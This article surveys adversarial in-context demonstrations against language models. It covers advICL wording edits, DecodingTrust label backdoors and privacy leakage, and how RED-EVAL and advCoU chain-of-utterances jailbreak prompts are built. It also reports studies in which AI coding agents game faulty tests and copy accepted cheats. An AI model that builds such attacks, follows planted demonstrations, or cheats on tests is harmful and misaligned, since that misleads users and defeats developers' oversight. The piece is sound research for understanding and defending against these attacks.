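# Adversarial In-Context Demonstrations as an Attack on the Trustworthiness of Language Models

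## In-context learning, instruction tuning and safety training

If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and ends with an untranslated English word, a large language model will usually supply the French. The prompt doesn't have to name the task because the examples indicate it. This ability can also work against the model's developers. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) showed that some models imitate examples in which an assistant insults its user or answers requests it should refuse.

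A demonstration, or shot, is an example request and answer placed in the prompt before the real request. It is adversarial if someone chose or altered it to make the model's next answer wrong or harmful. The results can include toxic language, biased judgements, false answers and the disclosure of private data, which researchers group together as failures of trustworthiness. How well adversarial demonstrations work depends partly on how the model was trained to handle examples, instructions and requests it should refuse.

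### In-context learning

In in-context learning, a model picks up a task or behaviour from demonstrations in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied this at scale in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, using GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. They gave the model an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one demonstration (one-shot), or with as many demonstrations as the prompt could hold (few-shot), typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Larger models also gained more from added demonstrations than smaller ones did, for instance when removing stray symbols from a word.

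Mo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Trustworthy are Open-Source LLMs?*, who tested open models with malicious demonstrations, write the process as

$$y = \mathcal{M}(x \mid C; \theta), \qquad C = \left(T, \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\theta$ its weights, $x$ the new input and $y$ the output. The context $C$ holds a task description $T$ and $n$ input-output pairs. In the translation example each $x_i$ is an English word and each $y_i$ its French equivalent. The weights $\theta$ are the same before and after, so if the model answers differently with the demonstrations than without them, the difference comes from $C$ (or from chance, where the software samples answers at random).

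For tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li et al., 2023) describes a version in which the model scores every candidate given $C$ and $x$, and the highest-scoring one is selected. The survey also distinguishes in-context learning from older few-shot methods, which adjust a model's parameters on a small set of examples. Results depend on which demonstrations a prompt contains, how they are formatted and in what order they appear. When Dong and colleagues compared three automatic ways of choosing demonstrations, the average score over five datasets ranged from 34.9 to 54.4 for GPT-2, a model from 2019, but only from 70.5 to 71.5 for the much newer Llama 3. An attacker can therefore vary the choice, format and order of demonstrations as well as their number, though some models are far more sensitive to such changes than others.

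The word "learning" is slightly too strong, because Brown and colleagues left open whether a model acquires a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. Recognition seems especially plausible for harmful behaviour, since web text contains plenty of insults and bad advice.

### From base model to chat model

The version of GPT-3 that Brown and colleagues tested was a base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Turning a base model into a chat model takes several more rounds of training, together called post-training. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and intermediate models from every stage.

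In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two shorter phases. The first used 100 billion tokens and emphasized mathematics, code and question answering, and the second used long documents. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or several more questions of the same kind, since both are plausible continuations. However, the boundary between base and chat models has blurred somewhat. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and samples of step-by-step reasoning in the 100-billion-token phase.

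Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce example answers. Each example pairs an instruction with a good response, and training adjusts the weights to make that response more probable (formally, to lower its negative log-likelihood). When the examples cover many kinds of instructions, developers also call this instruction tuning, and the resulting model instruction-tuned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, reports using 2.1 million examples at this stage.

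Example answers are a poor way to teach a model that one acceptable answer is better than another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same request, and a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher predicted rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. OpenAI built InstructGPT this way in 2022. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of much larger base models guided only by a prompt.

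Preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, does not always need a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) updates the weights directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The Olmo 3 recipe uses about 150,000 such pairs, then a final round of reinforcement learning that rewards, among other things, answers that a program can verify.

### Following instructions and refusing them

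Safety training mostly applies these same methods to different examples. In the supervised version, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with ordinary answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the objective as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{i} \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{j} \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

where $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood of a response, $x_h$ a harmful request, $y_r$ a refusal, $x_b$ a benign request and $y_a$ a helpful answer. The coefficient $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. A larger value puts more weight on safety and may cost usefulness, for instance when the model begins to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

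Preference training can also teach refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) used a refusal as the preferred answer and the fine-tuned model's response as the rejected one. It compared human-written refusals with refusals that the model produced under a special system prompt, and adopted the model-generated ones.

Following instructions and refusing harmful ones are separate behaviors that a model must learn, and the same weights have to encode both. Instruction tuning teaches a model to do what the prompt asks. Refusal is an exception that depends on what the request is for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes a similar exception. Under it, a model should obey users and developers unless a request falls into a category that calls for refusal or for a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as it safely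 can.

A trial by Ettinger and colleagues offers some evidence that safety training and instruction tuning teach different things. They added one kind of data at a time to a basic fine-tuning mixture for the older OLMo 2. With the basic mixture alone, the model scored 61.7 on IFEval, a test of precise instruction following. Extra instruction-following data raised the score to 74.1, while extra safety data lowered it to 56.0, about as much as extra code or science data did. Examples of refusal therefore seem to teach little about following instructions.

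Olmo 3 also kept improving at following instructions after supervised fine-tuning, while its safety declined slightly. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark to the 7-billion-parameter version and counted final answers that gave substantive help. The base model gave such answers to 39.0% of requests, and the chat version to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The rate then rose with DPO and was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues found that the model's IFEval score, a measure of instruction following, rose from 81.7 to about 86 over those same later stages.

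Ettinger and colleagues also trained some versions by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Among these, Latif and colleagues found an unsafe rate of 10.3% in the version trained only on instruction following and 55.7% in the one trained on general chat. The individual figures should be read with caution because the models differ in their training data and objectives. The measure also scores a useless answer as safe, so a low rate does not always mean that a model has learned to refuse. OpenAI also sees a need to treat instruction following and safety boundaries separately. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists both among the behaviours that often require different techniques and fail in different ways.

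Adversarial demonstrations exploit this division. A prompt full of harmful compliance demonstrations, in which an assistant answers harmful requests instead of refusing them, gives a model that has learned to follow patterns a clear one to follow. Only the model's refusal training discourages it from doing so.

### Message roles

A chat application assembles a list of messages, each with a role that indicates its source. Software then converts the list into a single sequence of tokens, using special tokens to mark the boundaries. In Llama 3.1, the model that Ackerman and Panickssery used, a header naming the role precedes each message and an end marker closes it. Ettinger and colleagues gave Olmo 3 a separate "environment" role for the output of tools the model can call, such as search engines, and added tokens to its vocabulary to mark tool use.

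| Role | Usual source | What training encourages |
|---|---|---|
| System or developer | The model's provider or the application's builder | Obey it |
| User | The end user, or an application passing in data | Respond to it, within limits |
| Assistant | The model itself | Continue in this vein |
| Tool | Programs, files, web pages | Use it as information |

These habits come from the kind of text that appears in each role during post-training. According to Ackerman and Panickssery, training never includes a system message that orders the model to do something bad, and the rewarded conversations show the model obeying system messages correctly. Training optimizes the assistant text, so that text usually shows the model being helpful while observing its limits. User and tool text comes from other sources and may contain rude words, errors or harmful requests. A harmful answer under an assistant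 tag is therefore unusual, because it has the form that the model has learned to continue but content that safety training tried to keep out of that position.

Developers also train models to prioritize conflicting instructions by role. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) found that training on examples of these conflicts made a model far more robust than stating the ranking in a system message did. The details differ between providers. Anthropic's interface, for example, carries tool results inside user messages, though *When Context Gets Root* (2026) still assigns them to the lower, tool level. In OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec*, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages, while assistant and tool messages carry no authority. OpenAI reorganized the document around five values in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new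 version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

In principle, then, a false record of an assistant's past misconduct should not authorize anything. It might still have an effect for two reasons. First, the ranking settles conflicts between instructions, but a demonstration can convey a way of behaving without containing any instruction. Second, the tags do not fully determine how a model treats a passage, since Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models also infer the source of text from its style.

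### The threat model

A threat model specifies what an attacker can and cannot do. Here the attacker controls some of the text in the prompt ($C$ and sometimes $x$) but cannot change the weights $\theta$. This excludes poisoning the training data and fine-tuning the model on harmful answers. Because the weights stay the same, the attack does not affect a new conversation without the demonstrations.

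Mo and colleagues restricted themselves to attacks of this kind because developers can do little to stop people from retraining a model once its weights are released. Developers can, however, make the released version as trustworthy as possible. The attack used by Mo and colleagues leaves each test question unchanged and alters only the material around it.

The most obvious attacker is the user. Someone typing into a chat window can invent an entire dialogue, but all of it arrives inside one user message. Developers with API access have more freedom. OpenAI lets them send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages the model never wrote, so an invented history can carry real role tags. Anyone running an open model on their own hardware also controls the full prompt. They could change the weights too, but that would be a different attack.

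The attacker may also be a third party, in which case the user is a possible victim. Applications routinely insert web pages, emails, retrieved documents and tool results into the prompt, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that production systems combine such material with demonstrations and earlier conversation in one context. A third party is in a weaker position in one respect, because the application decides where the text goes and under which role. A model is less likely to imitate a passage presented as a document to consult than a record of the assistant's own answers. This protection disappears if the application draws its demonstrations from a collection that outsiders can edit.

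## What makes a demonstration adversarial

A demonstration is adversarial if someone chose or altered it to cause a bad answer, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Its content alone is not enough to tell, because an attacker can mislead a model with examples that are all true, and a prompt can contain mislabelled or offensive examples that nobody put there to cause harm.

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, draw a related distinction between a correct example and a useful one. An example $(x_i, y_i)$ is correct if $y_i = g(x_i)$, where $g$ is the rule that gives the right answer to every input of the task. Its utility is the difference it makes to the model's errors:

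$$\text{utility}(i) = R(D \setminus i) - R(D)$$

Here $D$ is the full set of demonstrations, $D \setminus i$ is the same set without example $i$, and $R$ is the expected error on test questions. If the utility is negative, the model does better without the example. Correctness depends only on the example and the task, but utility also depends on the model, the other examples and the test questions. Neither depends on anyone's intentions, so an example can be correct and damaging without being adversarial.

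Attackers can corrupt four different things. The table illustrates them with a task in which the model labels film reviews as positive or negative.

| What the attacker corrupts | Harmless illustration | Are the labels correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of an example | "A wonderful film" becomes "A wondreful film" and keeps the label "positive" | Yes |
| The label, or its relation to the input | "A wonderful film" carries the label "negative", or every review with a certain nonsense word carries the label "positive" | Not always |
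| The mix of examples | Every comedy shown is positive and every drama negative | Yes |
| The conduct of the assistant | The assistant gives the right label but mocks the reviewer | Often |

### Corrupted wording

In May 2023, Wang, Liu and colleagues described an attack called advICL in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*. It changes only the wording of the examples and leaves the labels, the task description and the test question untouched. They tested it on GPT2-XL, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations. The models had to classify four things: the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), the topic of short articles (DBpedia), the type of a question (TREC) and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE).

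In the notation introduced earlier, the attack searches for small edits $\delta_i$ that make the correct answer less probable:

$$\min_{\delta} \; P\left(y_{\text{test}} \mid C_\delta, x_{\text{test}}\right), \qquad C_\delta = \left(T, \{(x_i + \delta_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}\right)$$

A program ranks the words in the demonstrations by importance and tries several small changes to each, such as swapping two letters. It keeps the change that most lowers the probability of the correct answer, if the edited example stays close in meaning to the original. The search ends when the model answers wrongly or the program runs out of attempts. The program needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

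The accuracy of LLaMA-7B, in per cent, fell as follows when edited demonstrations replaced clean ones.

| Task | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 71.0 → 28.8 | 78.4 → 6.8 | 77.8 → 1.8 |
| SST-2 | 69.0 → 40.0 | 81.8 → 45.8 | 92.2 → 40.2 |
| TREC | 53.4 → 31.0 | 51.0 → 11.0 | 58.4 → 5.4 |
| RTE | 73.4 → 16.4 | 59.0 → 0.2 | 61.8 → 0.0 |

The attack success rate, here the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, rose with the number of demonstrations for every model and task. For LLaMA-7B on DBpedia, it was 59% with one demonstration and 98% with eight. Part of this increase probably comes from the experiment's design, because each added demonstration gives the attacker another text to edit. The experiment doesn't show that a fixed number of edits does more damage in a longer prompt.

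Human annotators judged about nine in ten of the successful demonstrations to be coherent, grammatical and fluent, so a person checking them might not notice the attack. But each search targeted a single test question. When Wang, Liu and colleagues reused the edited examples with other questions, LLaMA-7B lost about 30% of its accuracy on DBpedia and almost none on RTE. A second version of the attack, which searched for edits that worked on 15 questions at once, raised the loss to more than 70% on DBpedia but only 10% to 20% on RTE.

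Changes in wording can do damage even when nobody has searched for edits that mislead the model. Qiu and colleagues reversed the sentiment of film reviews, for instance by turning "I can say" into "I can't say" before some praise, and updated the labels so that they stayed correct. With 32 such examples, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the reviews with neutral statements of fact did much less harm, which suggests that the models had picked up a misleading pattern and not simply lost track of the task. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models, which are much newer, lost almost no accuracy. However, nobody had searched for edits that would mislead those models, so we can't infer from this result how well they would withstand advICL.

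### Corrupted labels

The simplest way to corrupt labels is to swap them. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) writes an inverted set of demonstrations as $\{(x_i, \phi(y^*(x_i)))\}$, where $y^*$ is the true label and $\phi$ swaps the labels, for example positive for negative. It concludes that small models cannot learn to flip their labels from such demonstrations. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested learned flipped labels from context, including some with just over a billion parameters. That test covered only tasks that depend on understanding the text provided, which may explain part of the disagreement.

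A backdoor is more selective. The attacker pairs a trigger, such as a nonsense word, with a chosen label and hopes that the model will give this label whenever the trigger appears. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, June 2023) tested this on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as part of a broad study of trustworthiness. Each prompt contained 16 film reviews, written as user messages, with their labels as the assistant's replies.

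In one arrangement, the researchers took 16 negative reviews, added the trigger to eight of them, and relabelled those eight as positive. When the trigger was a nonsense word, GPT-4 gave the attacker's label to 89% of test reviews containing it, compared with 30% for GPT-3.5. When the trigger was a neutral sentence, the figures were 97% and 22%. GPT-4 still labelled 95% of ordinary reviews correctly, so testing the system without the trigger would not have revealed the attack. Triggers based on sentence structure or a biblical style worked only about a third of the time on GPT-4.

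The surrounding examples made a large difference. When the researchers started from randomly chosen reviews instead of negative ones, the nonsense word succeeded only 11% of the time on GPT-4. Presumably many reviews without the trigger were now positive too, which made the trigger a weaker clue.

The effect of position is harder to establish. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that backdoored examples work better close to the test question, but their results show the opposite. GPT-3.5 gave the attacker's label to 62% of triggered reviews when the backdoored examples came first and to 6% when they came last. For GPT-4, the rates were 86% and 45%. Qiu and colleagues found that the effect varied by model, with altered examples doing more damage near the end for Llama-2-7B and near the beginning for Llama-3.1-8B.

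Unlike advICL, a backdoor also requires its trigger to appear in the real request, so the attacker must either influence that request or pick a phrase that users are likely to type.

### A misleading mix

Some sets of examples mislead although every label in them is correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried three ways of selecting them.

A counterfactual example is a near-copy of the test question with a different right answer. Language models tend to repeat nearby text, so the researchers tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would wrongly copy the example's label. The example mostly helped. On a task of detecting an adjective in a sentence, GPT-3.5 scored 55% without demonstrations and 100% with one counterfactual, while GPT-4 rose from 81% to 99%. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 stayed at about 90%. If an attacker inserted a counterfactual to cause an error,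 it would still be an adversarial demonstration even if it improved the answer.

Another selection created a spurious correlation, in which a superficial feature goes with one answer in the examples but not in general. Half of the 16 examples shared a grammatical feature and had the same answer, and the other half were ordinary examples with the opposite answer. All the test questions had the feature, but the right answer was "follows" for half and "does not follow" for the rest.

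The results were mixed. One feature was a statement placed inside a report of someone's belief or knowledge, as in "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted". When the demonstrations paired this feature with the answer "does not follow", GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 58% to 51%, and its accuracy on the two kinds of question differed by 98 percentage points. The difference was already 84 points without demonstrations, so they worsened an existing bias. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same questions rose from 59% to 78%. A correlation based on one type of relative clause raised GPT-4's accuracy from 95% to 100%.

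The remaining experiment concerned demographic imbalance. Given a description of a person, the model predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The prompt contained 32 examples, and the researchers varied the difference between the shares of men and women shown as high earners. At 0 the shares were equal, and at 1 every man shown earned more than $50,000 and no woman did. They measured unfairness as

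$$M = \left| P(\hat{y}=1 \mid \text{male}) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid \text{female}) \right|$$

where $\hat{y}=1$ is a prediction of high income. On 200 test cases in which men and women were equally likely to be high earners, $M$ rose from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-4 and from 0.033 to 0.12 for GPT-3.5 as the imbalance went from 0 to 1. At 0.5 it had barely moved for either model, so only an extreme selection had a clear effect here.

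Examples can also reduce bias. On a test set in which men earned more, 32 balanced examples lowered GPT-4's $M$ from 0.71 to 0.30. Accuracy fell from 85.5% to 75.0%, perhaps because sex helped predict income in that test set.

### Corrupted conduct

An accurate demonstration can also be adversarial if it shows behaviour the assistant should avoid. The most familiar case is a demonstration in which the assistant complies with a harmful request. Mo and colleagues' advCoU attack adds scripted thoughts in which the assistant appears to justify its bad behaviour.

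Wang, Chen and colleagues studied this kind of corruption with private data. They used about 3,300 pairs of names and email addresses from the published emails of the Enron Corporation, which the models had probably seen in training. The demonstrations were true pairs belonging to other people, and the model had to supply a new person's address. When the prompt revealed the domain of the address (the part after the @ sign), GPT-4 answered one phrasing of the question correctly 19% of the time without demonstrations, 32% with one and 48% with five. When the demonstrations came from other domains, both models were right less than 1% of the time, which means much of the information came from the attacker.

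In another test, the private details were in the conversation itself, and the system message told the model to protect them. GPT-4 withheld all 18 kinds of information, from phone numbers to passwords, when it saw no demonstrations or saw demonstrations of refusal. After one demonstration in which the assistant revealed someone's details, GPT-4 began to leak email addresses and phone numbers. After three, both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 leaked every kind. GPT-3.5 had leaked several kinds even without demonstrations, so GPT-4's change is clearer evidence that the demonstrations overrode an instruction.

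The effect of these demonstrations also depends on how the prompt presents them. Liu and colleagues found that when a prompt presented harmful answers as behaviour to continue, some models, but not all, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

### How other attacks differ

A demonstration lets the model infer the harmful behavior that an instruction would state explicitly. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared the two by taking the weakest arrangement of backdoored examples and adding a sentence to the task description that named the trigger and the label to give. The attack success rate rose from 11% to 100% on GPT-4 and from 17% to 35% on GPT-3.5. Because an instruction can have such a large effect, experiments that add instructions and examples together, such as those with advCoU, cannot show how much the examples contributed.

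An attacker can also hide an instruction in a web page or email that an application retrieves, which is called indirect prompt injection. The retrieved text might contain adversarial demonstrations instead of an instruction, or it might contain both. In either case, indirect prompt injection is the method of getting the demonstrations into the prompt.

Backdoored demonstrations and poisoned training data can both teach a model to associate a trigger with a label, but training on poisoned data stores the association in the model's weights.

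An attacker can also use a prefill, which supplies the first words of the answer to the real request, such as an agreeable opening phrase, for the model to continue. The prefill is part of the current answer $y$, not of any earlier pair $(x_i, y_i)$. It can work without demonstrations, although an attacker may use both.

### Cases at the boundary

Suppose an analyst picks 32 customer records at random, and by chance most of the men have high incomes and most of the women do not. The resulting prompt could be identical to one that an attacker designed to produce biased predictions. Only the attacker's prompt is adversarial under the definition, but the model cannot distinguish the two because it receives the same tokens, and a filter that checks for signs of malice would miss both. Experiments with deliberately unbalanced examples therefore also provide evidence about honest mistakes.

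In a company directory, a correct pair of name and email address may be a proper example of the task. Correctness in the sense of Qiu and colleagues cannot determine whether the pair is adversarial, because it takes the task as given, and here the task itself may be objectionable. The pair is adversarial if someone includes it to make the model disclose another person's address without permission. It may also violate the privacy of the person it names, but that harm occurs whether or not the model imitates it.

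The hardest case has no attacker. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by cheating, among AI agents that could see one another's work. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong result, so correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited code written to fit particular tests and told the agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents in a team could open a file containing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software marked each submission accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it did not.

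In one experiment, working agents wrote every submission, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, when the shared file of submissions was still empty. In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The cheating code was a demonstration because it paired a request with an answer. It was not adversarial, because the agent that wrote the code was trying to pass its own test and nobody had selected the code to influence other agents.

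The example explains only part of the cheating. The team instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and this sentence alone had a large effect. When single agents read it without seeing any teammates' code, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and no such sentence. But when Vaid removed the sentence and left an accepted cheat in the file, 68 of 84 agents still copied it, compared with 81 when the sentence was present.

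Marking the cheat as unacceptable gave partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too. A rejected submission still shows how to get past the faulty test. Describing the file as information only helped little, reducing cheating by the older model GPT-4.1 from 86% to 80%. This suggests that such a note is a weak safeguard when the text solves the model's immediate problem. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat worked better, reducing cheaters from 54 to 18 of 84 agents when the cheat carried no label. But once the software had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

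Cheating carried over to new problems within a conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem whose file was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. This is consistent with an effect of the context, since the weights never changed. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents with unlabelled submissions, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

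Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the 17 experiments, which makes those experiments closer to an attack than the one with working teammates. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and 14 of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. In the others, behavior differed greatly between models. One accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated.

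That ranking may not hold elsewhere. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained a small open model until it cheated on its tests, then gave its code to other models as reference examples. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, cheated in 52% of its submissions after three examples and in 85% after ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. Hu and colleagues caution that a model with a low rate may have failed to recognise the trick or been unable to reproduce it, rather than declined to cheat.

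## How chain-of-utterances prompts are built

A chain-of-utterances prompt is a dialogue, written entirely by the attacker, between one character who asks questions and another who answers them. It breaks off partway through the second character's last reply, leaving the model to finish it. The characters' names are ordinary words, not the special tokens that mark real roles, so an attacker can put the whole script into a single user message.

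### RED-EVAL

Bhardwaj and Poria (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment*, introduced this kind of prompt in August 2023 as a safety test called RED-EVAL. The questioner, Red-LM, wants harmful information, and the assistant, Base-LM, is willing to give it. The prompt has four main parts:

- an example in which Red-LM asks a question and Base-LM answers it
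- instructions on how Base-LM should respond
- a scripted internal thought before Base-LM's answer, which the attacker writes and presents as the assistant's private reasoning
- the real question from Red-LM, followed by an unfinished reply from Base-LM

The scripted thought is about giving a full and helpful answer, with no regard for any harm the answer might do. It contains no wish to cause harm, and Mo and colleagues later described such thoughts as benign.

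The test used 200 harmful questions from an earlier study. Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues had found in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* (2022) that models were more likely to produce harmful output when asked to reason step by step. Bhardwaj and Poria used this technique, chain-of-thought prompting, as a comparison. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful, and its labels matched those of three human experts more than 98% of the time on a sample of 400 answers. The attack success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

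| Model | Plain question | Step-by-step prompt | RED-EVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 65.1 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0.5 | 72.8 |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.7 | 49.0 | 83.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.5 | 53.2 | 87.5 |
| StableBeluga-13B | 2.6 | 63.0 | 91.5 |
| StableBeluga-7B | 10.2 | 75.5 | 91.5 |
| Vicuna-FT-7B | 9.5 | 46.5 | 86.0 |
| Llama2-FT-7B | 72.2 | 86.0 | 89.6 |
| Starling (blue) | 1.5 | 48.5 | 76.5 |
| Starling (blue-red) | 5.0 | 57.0 | 85.5 |

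On the eight open models, RED-EVAL succeeded 86% of the time on average and the step-by-step prompt 60%, an advantage of about 27 percentage points. Bhardwaj and Poria report an advantage of 39 points, but their average for the step-by-step prompt includes its near-zero results on GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

The open models are also a narrow group. Five of the eight are versions of Vicuna, including two Starling models that Bhardwaj and Poria had fine-tuned for safety, and Llama2-FT-7B answered most of the harmful questions without any attack. The attack succeeded less often on models with more safety training. *Language Model Unalignment* (Bhardwaj and Poria, October 2023) reported success rates for the chain-of-utterances prompt of 26.5% and 48.0% on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2-chat, and of 17% and 15% on Claude 1.3 and Claude 2.

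The figures for GPT-4 and ChatGPT exclude the roughly one in six requests that OpenAI's content filter blocked. If those count as failed attacks, the success rates fall to 54.0% and 61.5%. On a larger set of 1,960 harmful questions, again excluding blocked requests, RED-EVAL succeeded 61.2% of the time on GPT-4 and 72.8% on ChatGPT.

Bhardwaj and Poria also tested the prompt without the internal thoughts. Success over all 200 questions fell from 54.0% to 32.0% on GPT-4 and from 61.5% to 55.0% on ChatGPT. ChatGPT's drop of 13 questions may be partly chance, but GPT-4's drop of 44 is unlikely to be, so the thoughts helped, at least on GPT-4. Even without them, the prompt drew harmful answers to about a third of the questions from GPT-4 and more than half from ChatGPT. Both models had refused almost all of the questions when asked plainly.

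Changing the example question had less consistent effects. In a trial on GPT-4 with ten test questions, the attack succeeded on three to six of them, depending on which of five harmful examples the prompt used. Bhardwaj and Poria then swapped three of those examples for harmless counterparts, such as a question about giving data to medical researchers in place of one about stealing it. Successes fell from six to four with one swap and from six to two with another, but rose from three to five with the third. Ten questions are too few to measure the effect of the swaps, but the attack did not require a harmful example question.

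The instructions mattered most. Bhardwaj and Poria report that success dropped to nearly zero without them, but give no exact figure. An example with a scripted thought was apparently not enough to make RED-EVAL work. The instructions alone may not have been enough either, since no run used them without the example.

Small changes in wording could also matter. A variant with a longer example answer and a request for more detail did about as well as the original prompt on the open models and ChatGPT. On GPT-4, however, its success rate was 36.7%, compared with 65.1% for the original.

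### What advCoU changed

In November 2023, Mo and colleagues adapted the dialogue to test eight aspects of trustworthiness and called the result advCoU. RED-EVAL measures whether a model answers questions that it should refuse. In most advCoU tests, the model is allowed to answer, and it fails if its judgement is wrong or biased.

For each aspect, Mo and colleagues wrote one malicious demonstration in which the assistant, now called Target-LM, makes the mistake the attacker wants. They also rewrote the internal thoughts, most of which now state the bad aim directly.

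| Aspect | What the questioner asks for | Aim stated in the scripted thought |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | The rest of an unfinished sentence | Use rude and toxic language |
| Stereotypes | An opinion on a stereotype | Support the questioner's view and begin by agreeing |
| Ethics | A verdict on an immoral act | Treat the act as "not wrong" |
| Hallucination | The answer that a given text supports | Choose the answer that the text does not support |
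| Fairness | A prediction of whether someone earns over $50,000 | Answer "no" if the person is a woman |
| Sycophancy | An opinion on a false sum | Agree with the questioner |
| Privacy | Someone's phone number, from a list in the prompt | Answer from the text provided |
| Robustness | Whether one sentence follows from another | Always give the same label |

The thought for privacy describes ordinary reading comprehension and states no harmful goal. The template also includes no request to keep the phone numbers secret, but Mo and colleagues still count a correct answer as a leak.

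In the hallucination test, a model following the stated aim has to work out which answer the text supports and then give the other one. A model that does this reliably can identify the supported answer, so its wrong answers are evidence that it followed the prompt rather than misread the text. A model that can't tell the two answers apart would still choose the wrong one about half the time.

### The false sum, part by part

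The sycophancy prompt shows the construction without any harmful content. Sycophancy is the habit of agreeing with users regardless of the facts. Mo and colleagues took their test items from the 2,500 false additions, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, that Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) created for *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*.

The script opens with small talk in which the questioner proposes a discussion and the assistant offers to help. These lines introduce the two speakers and present the assistant as cooperative before anything false appears.

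The questioner then endorses a false sum and asks what the assistant thinks of it. This request alone might lead the assistant to agree. Wei and colleagues tested Flan-PaLM, a family of instruction-tuned Google models. All but the smallest rejected false sums almost every time when the user gave no opinion, but the models tended to agree when the user endorsed the sum. The prompt contained no demonstration and no instruction to agree, although the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics. Other models may not have this weakness, since Wei and colleagues saw little sycophancy from ChatGPT or Google's Bard in preliminary trials.

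A block of instructions then tells the model to support the questioner's opinion, include internal thoughts, prioritize a direct response, and avoid any words that suggest ethics, fairness or legal issues. The block ends by encouraging agreement. The ban on ethical language probably makes little difference to a question about arithmetic, but in the toxicity and stereotype prompts it excludes the words a model would normally use to refuse.

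The assistant's scripted reply begins with an internal thought that it needs to agree with the questioner. This thought could guide the model as reasoning, or it could simply repeat the instruction in the first person. The models of 2023 had no separate channel for reasoning, so the "internal thought" label was just more text in the prompt. For newer models that reason before answering, Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style affects whether the model treats it as its own reasoning more than its label does.

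After the thought, the assistant agrees that the sum is correct. This completes the demonstration, which pairs a request with a bad answer. A model might infer that it should accept false sums, or that it should agree with this questioner about anything. Or it might learn only the format, a thought in brackets followed by one short sentence.

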